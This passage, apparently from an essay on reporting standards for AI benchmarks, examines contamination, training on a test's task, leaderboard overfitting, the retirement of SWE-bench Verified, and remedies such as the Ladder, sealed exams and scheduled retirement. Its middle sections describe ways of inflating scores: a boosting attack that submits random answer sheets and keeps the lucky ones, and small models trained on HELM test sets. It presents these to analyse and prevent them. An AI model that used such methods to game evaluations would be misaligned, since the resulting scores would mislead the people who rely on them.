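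More disclosure would not be enough without some consequence. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, noting that labs had found evidence of memorisation. Anthropic published a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7, and both companies kept using the scores. The footnotes are honest, and a disclosure standard could require little more, but most readers will remember only the score.

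A leaderboard owner could put pressure on developers by refusing to list any score that lacks an audit trail. This would work best if developers badly want to appear in the ranking, and less well if the owner depends on their fees or on early access to their models. It wouldn't affect the tables that developers publish themselves when they launch a model. For those, the pressure would have to come from customers and journalists who decline to repeat a score until someone has checked the test behind it.

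## Whether a fixed set of public benchmarks leads to overfitting

An audit trail lets readers see how people checked a benchmark, but it doesn't stop developers from training their models for it. The last premise in the argument for reporting standards was that developers won't do this. A suite standard makes that premise hardest to defend, because it gives every developer the same list of tests to train for. Developers who now spread their effort over hundreds of benchmarks might concentrate on a dozen. The scores would then be easier to compare but would reveal less about the models.

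Developers also train for benchmarks that nobody requires them to report. Most reported SWE-bench Verified for over a year, though no rule required it. So we need to know how much training for known tests already distorts scores, and whether the owners of a suite could limit that distortion.

### Three effects that people call overfitting

Strictly, a model overfits a benchmark if it scores higher there than it would on fresh items of the same kind. People also use the word more loosely, and it then covers three effects:

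- Reuse of test items, or contamination.
- Training on the test's task or format, without its items.
- Repeated tuning, in which the developer tests one version after another and keeps the changes that raise the visible score.

The table shows what happens to the advantage a model gains in each way.

| Source of the advantage | On fresh items of the same kind | On a different test of the same ability |
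|---|---|---|
| Reuse of test items | Disappears | Disappears |
| Training on the test's task | Remains | Disappears, unless the training taught the ability itself |
| Repeated tuning | The lucky part disappears | The lucky part disappears |

Training on the task is therefore not overfitting in the strict sense, and fresh questions in the same format can't reveal it.

In their own checks, developers mostly look for reused benchmark items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench, for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a check can find copied or paraphrased items, but it can't measure how much a model gains on Terminal-Bench from practising other command-line tasks.

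Developers can also target a benchmark when they choose a model's pretraining data, before the model has practised any tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method for choosing web documents this way. The researchers scored a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trained a classifier on those scores, and used it to rank and filter the whole collection. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest question, where 1 is a perfect match. A search for copied benchmark questions would probably find little in these documents, although the developer chose them with the benchmark in mind.

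### How repeated tuning inflates a score

Trying more variants and keeping the luckiest raises a score slowly, because the best of 50 is only a little luckier than the best of ten. Using each score to design the next variant can raise it much faster.

Suppose a benchmark has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and its owner will score any answer sheet. A contestant submits 400 sheets filled in at random. About half of them score slightly above 50%. The contestant keeps these and submits one more sheet, which gives the majority's answer to each question. Every sheet in the majority agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds these small advantages together. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call this a boosting attack. For *k* random sheets and *n* questions, the expected score of the final sheet is roughly

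- Φ(√(*k* / (π*n*)))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote of the sheets above 50% | Majority vote on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |

The final answer sheet reflects no knowledge of the subject, so it does no better than chance on new questions. Real developers don't submit random answers, but a developer that keeps every change followed by a small rise in the score will similarly collect changes that were merely lucky on those items.

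### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard that reveals less to contestants. The owner compares each new score with the one on display. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed margin, the owner rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it. Otherwise the old score stays, and the contestant learns only that the improvement was too small. The following invented example uses a margin of one point.

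| Submission | Score on the secret items | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 71% |
| 4 | 70.2% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 71% |
| 6 | 73.2% | 73% |

After the second submission, the contestant can't tell whether the change helped by 0.6 points, did nothing or did harm. A published score that starts at 70% and rises in steps of one point can rise at most 30 times, however many submissions follow, so nearly all of them give the contestant very little information to exploit.

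Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any stage, between the published score and the true score of the best submission so far. They proved three results for *k* submissions and *n* items, leaving out constant factors:

- On an ordinary leaderboard that publishes every score precisely, the error can reach √(*k*/*n*).
- With the Ladder and a well-chosen margin, it is very unlikely to exceed (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).
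- No leaderboard can guarantee an error below √(log *k* / *n*).

With 4,000 items, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten and the second by only about 1.1. The Ladder's guarantee is still loose: with 4,000 items and 100 submissions, the full formula ensures with 95% confidence only that the published score is within about 20 points of the true score, even with the best choice of margin. Most language-model benchmarks have far fewer items, so the guarantee would be looser for them.

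The Ladder did much better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt ran the boosting attack against a leaderboard with 4,000 secret answers. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed a large false gain, while the Ladder's error was no larger than the luckiest random sheet would produce. Their version sets its own margin, equal to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best on the same items. For two models that disagree on 51 of 500 items and are three points apart, that margin is about 1.4 points, so the owner would publish the improvement.

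The Ladder has three limits as a protection for a required suite. The most serious is that it works only while the answers are secret. A developer that has a public benchmark's answer key can privately test a thousand versions of its model and see their exact scores.

Contestants can also get around it by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If ten developers share what they learn, or one developer opens ten accounts, the benchmark's owner needs about ten times as many items.

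The Ladder also conflicts with openness, because it depends on withholding most scores. Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish every score so that developers couldn't hide their failures. A benchmark's owner could satisfy both aims by publishing the number of submissions immediately and their scores once the test is retired.

### What happened to older tests

Despite the theory, several studies found little overfitting from repeated tuning. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, computes a public ranking on one part of the secret answers and the final ranking on another. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public part than on the final one. Overfitting would produce the opposite result, and the difference was small enough that it could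 have been due to chance.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019, finding little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. This may be because contestants use the public score sensibly. Blum and Hardt point out that those who use it only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

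ImageNet provides a longer test, because researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same images for years. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and gains on the old images came with slightly larger gains on the new ones. If overfitting from years of tuning had caused the drop, the more recent models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) cites this and similar work as evidence that rankings on older benchmarks carried over well to new data, even when the scores did not.

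Language models are a harder case because developers train them on much of the public web, which may include the test. The best-known example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set in the same style. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new set for models in the Phi and Mistral families, with the same pattern at nearly all model sizes. The leading models of the time lost very little accuracy, which suggests that the new problems weren't much harder and that some developers' models had overfitted.

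A shared list of tests is less of a problem if all developers overfit by the same amount, because their ranking stays the same. The drop in scores was roughly uniform for ImageNet but uneven on GSM1k, where it would have changed comparisons between developers. The GSM1k result is evidence that developers overfit by different amounts.

### Training on the test's task

Fresh items can't detect practice on the same type of problem, so researchers needed another method to measure it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 open models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split them into models trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention practices such as mixing exam-style questions into the first stage of training. They then fitted the equation

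- accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

where *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining (the first stage), *c* is the point at which models start to beat guessing and *α* is how fast they improve after that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same computing power.

They estimated *θ* first for the models as released, and then after training every model on the same task-specific data. This data consisted of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. They also trained a group of older models on it to see whether this would recreate the newer models' lead.

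| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models' lead, after equal training | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Lead of specially trained older models over untouched ones | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same lead, after equal training | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

A reader in early 2024 would have concluded from the released scores that developers had become much better at turning computing power into ability. After equal training, newer models improved only modestly on the best older ones that used similar computing power, and none of the remaining leads was statistically significant.

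Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked whether memorised items could explain the lead. They used two other tests, the science exam ARC and the common-sense test HellaSwag. In the usual versions, the model's answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in this format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple-choice exams with the options listed, newer models gained a lead about as large as on MMLU. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple-choice exams is the more likely explanation.

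The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training an older model on 600,000 mathematics problems presumably teaches it some mathematics. The extra training could therefore have closed the gap even if newer models had learned real mathematics during their original training. In that case, the 19-point lead would have reflected a useful ability that the older models lacked. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but say it makes comparisons misleading when one developer does much more of it than another.

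A standard that requires a fixed list of benchmarks would encourage developers to practise the tasks and formats on that list, and the multiple-choice experiment shows that such practice can put a model ahead even when no test items have leaked. But if every developer trains hard for the same tests, differences in preparation should shrink. The ranking may then become fairer even as the scores become less informative about other tasks, though no study has tested this.

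### Giving every model the same preparation

The correction can also be used to run benchmarks, a procedure Zhang and colleagues call train-before-test. For each of 24 benchmarks, they gave 61 open models the same extra training and then ranked them on that benchmark. This produced 1,464 trained models in total.

They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's *τ*, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average across benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks ranked an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between NQ-Open, a test of open-ended questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

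Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from differences in preparation. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of tests, since the researchers excluded six benchmarks partly because the extra training had failed to help many of the models. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

Train-before-test would be hard to require. The tester needs at least a thousand training examples for each benchmark and the ability to train every model, which companies often don't allow for their best ones. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs only one sample from the benchmark, though the tester must still be able to train the model. The model trains on that sample and then practises on the remaining test items. This brought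 rankings on GSM8K and the similar benchmark MathQA much closer together.

Unlike a launch table, the procedure measures how good a model could become with preparation. This matters to a company that plans to train the model further, but a customer who will use the model as sold needs its score without preparation.

Moritz Hardt is an author of both studies of task training, as well as *The Ladder* and the Kaggle survey, so much of the evidence in this field comes from one circle of researchers. He has a mixed view of benchmarks, which Quanta Magazine quotes him as calling "the mistake that made machine learning".

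### Small models that beat the leaders on HELM

*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* shows how far an unscrupulous developer could take the reuse of test items. The researchers trained six small models, with 23 million to 220 million parameters, on the test sets of HELM's lighter version. In one set-up, they trained each model on nine of the ten test sets and then tested it on all ten. The table compares one of the models, a 69-million-parameter version of BART, with the best legitimate score on HELM in May 2025.

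| Test | Best legitimate score | Small model | Had it seen the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% | 88.5% | Yes |
| MedQA | 86.3% | 86.5% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 98.0% | Yes |
| MATH | 92.0% | 93.5% | Yes |
| OpenBookQA | 97.2% | 0.0% | No |

The small model beat the best legitimate score on all nine tests it had seen. Its plain average over the ten tests was 83.7%, even though it scored zero on the tenth. A hypothetical model that matched the best legitimate score on every test would have averaged 76.7%. An operator that published only the average would have ranked a useless model first, but readers could have spotted the problem from the separate scores.

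OpenBookQA is a multiple-choice test, so even random guessing should earn some marks. A score of zero suggests that the model had lost the ability to answer in the required form, or had never had it. The experiment shows that open test sets give no protection against someone determined to cheat, but it is weak evidence of how much real developers gain from contamination, because a company couldn't sell a model that fails at everything outside the test. The more realistic danger is a capable model that gains a few points from items it has seen, which would not stand out in its reported scores.

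### Epoch AI's test for optimised benchmarks

If developers train for the benchmarks they report, their models should do better on those than on others. Ho and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading companies had ever reported a score on it. They estimated each model's capability once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten that none of the companies had reported, then repeated the comparison using different benchmarks to fix the scale.

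Models scored on average 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. At the paper's own rate, the gap is about 11 weeks of progress, or more than a fifth of a year, although Ho and colleagues describe it as a sixth.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the difference. The *p*-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, with an average of 0.22, so random splits often produced gaps as large as the original one. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting selectively.

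That is a fair description of the result, but the result is weak evidence that developers don't do these things. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could detect only a large effect. If the random gaps are roughly normally distributed, the average *p*-value implies that the real gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant. The ten best models in the data were within about 0.2 units of one another, so optimisation could have lifted a model from tenth place to first without the test detecting it.

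The definition also blurs the comparison. A benchmark that one company mentioned once counts as optimised for every model from every company. A developer can train for a benchmark without publishing a score on it, and training for a reported benchmark can improve scores on an unreported one of the same type. All of this would shrink the measured gap. The researchers also had good reason to leave out benchmarks created before 2024, since the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. But that removed MMLU and GSM8K, where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found large effects.

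Even a significant gap would have been ambiguous, since companies probably report tests of the abilities they care about most, and their models may really be better at those. Google DeepMind, one of the eight companies, funded the research and employs two of the paper's five authors. Nothing in the paper suggests that this affected the result, and the raw estimate points towards optimisation.

### SWE-bench Verified, from standard to retirement

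SWE-bench was released in 2023 and drew its tasks from bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. Many of the tasks were unclear or had faulty tests. OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, three per task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. AI developers soon began to include it regularly in the results tables they published with new models.

By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

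They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, leaving the best models almost no room to improve.

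OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, equivalent to 6.2 points on the full benchmark. For one task, the model's written reasoning included a setting that was required by the tests but not by the task, and gave the correct version of the software that had introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

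The evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks is strong. OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected real improvement goes beyond the figures it published, because it didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized or how each scored on the tasks it hadn't memorized. Some of what the models had memorized was also ordinary knowledge, such as when a popular program gained a feature. A human programmer who remembers that is not cheating, though it is unfair to test for the feature without asking for it. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because it made both the benchmark and some of the models ranked on it.

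This case only partly supports the objection to suites. The faulty tasks were unrelated to overfitting and would have capped scores even if no developer had trained for the benchmark. The contamination came from public code that developers would have wanted in their training data anyway. Both problems could therefore arise without a reporting rule. But a rule adopted in August 2024 would have made the consequences worse if it had required developers to keep reporting the score after the benchmark's publisher had abandoned it.

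OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, which it recommended as the replacement until its July audit.

### Hidden and refreshed items

Keeping the items secret is the most direct protection against reuse, and the Ladder depends on it, but it also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks and could pay engineers to read them. Only the owner of a secret test can check it this way, and the owner may not want to find errors. Secrecy is also incomplete, because developers who run a model on their own servers can see the questions when the model is tested.

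Good private test items are expensive. OpenAI commissions private tasks from professionals for GDPval, its test of office work, and uses trained reviewers to grade the answers. OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive" but increasingly necessary.

An owner could keep half of a benchmark secret and use the difference between the halves to detect overfitting. However, small differences take many items to detect. For a model that scores about 70% on *n* public and *n* secret items of equal difficulty, the standard error of the difference is

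- √(2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / *n*)

With 500 items in each half, the standard error of the gap between the halves is 2.9 points, so only a gap of 5.7 points or more would be statistically significant. Detecting a two-point gap would take about 4,000 items in each half. This check could catch overfitting as large as that reported for GSM1k, but not the few points that often separate leading models. It would also miss training on the task, which raises scores on both halves equally.

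Another way to deal with leaks is to refresh the test questions. LiveBench, for example, draws its questions from recent sources, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. However, scores from different batches are difficult to compare, since a new batch may be harder or easier than the last. Cruz and Aji point out that fresh questions also leave developers free to choose their own settings unless the benchmark's owner runs the tests.

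Correcting a benchmark's existing questions can matter as much as replacing them. Cruz and Aji cite a cleaned version of GSM8K on which Meta's Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models had made the same number of errors on the original version because faulty questions hid the difference.

### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji propose combining secrecy, a common harness and later publication in one event modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. It would work as follows:

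1. The organisers publish the rules, budgets and scoring method, but not the types of task.
2. Outside experts submit tasks in confidence. The organisers choose among them, lock the final set and publish its hash.
3. Developers submit a model, or commit to a fixed version of one, before anyone outside the task committee sees a question.
4. The organisers run every entry in the same harness.
5. They publish the results, followed by the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

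Keeping the type of task secret is the only one of these remedies that directly limits training on the task, because developers can't practise for a type of task they don't know about. It also limits selection among private variants, since a company that builds 27 versions has to choose one without seeing any of their exam scores.

This approach has serious drawbacks. Each event needs a new set of good tasks, and Cruz and Aji suggest that task writers should not enter models in the same round, which excludes many of the people best able to write the tasks. If the organisers find a scoring error, they have to rerun every entry. Companies that won't hand over their models would run them on their own servers, where the organisers can't rule out a hidden change or an undeclared tool. Cruz and Aji would therefore label those results as less certain, and most of the leading commercial models would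 get that label.

The results of a small exam also depend heavily on which tasks the committee chooses. Once the tasks are public, later models may train on them. With one exam a year, many models would be replaced before they could be tested on a sealed one. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, followed GPT-6 Astra after about two months. An annual exam could check whether the scores in launch tables are roughly right, but it couldn't replace those scores.

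Cruz and Aji acknowledge that they have not yet run such an exam. Their evidence shows that the problems are real, but it does not test whether the exam would solve them.

### Scheduled retirement

The owner of a suite could instead accept that every test eventually becomes unreliable and set an end date for each one when adding it. Developers would have less time to tune for the test, and nobody would have to argue about whether it was still sound. At the end date, the owner could publish the secret items and every score, including those that developers had chosen not to report. Outsiders could then look for faulty questions and for signs that models had seen the items.

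A retirement date alone is not enough, because tests lose their usefulness at different speeds. An 18-month term would have suited SWE-bench Verified but would have kept SWE-Bench Pro in use for more than a year after OpenAI gave up on it. The owner would need the power to withdraw a test early if an audit found serious faults. Retiring tests also creates a constant need for replacements.

Replacing a benchmark's items in stages would make its versions easier to compare. Suppose an owner holds 1,000 secret items and replaces the oldest 250 every three months. Each item then lasts a year, and consecutive versions share 750 items. If the owner keeps item-level data, it can compare a new model with the previous quarter's models on those 750 items without rerunning the old models. Models tested two quarters apart would share 500 items and models tested a year apart would share none, so longer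 comparisons would require reruns or a series of linked quarterly comparisons. The owner would also need 1,000 new items a year for a single benchmark, twice the number in SWE-bench Verified. Each item in SWE-bench Verified needed three reviewers, and many still turned out to be faulty.
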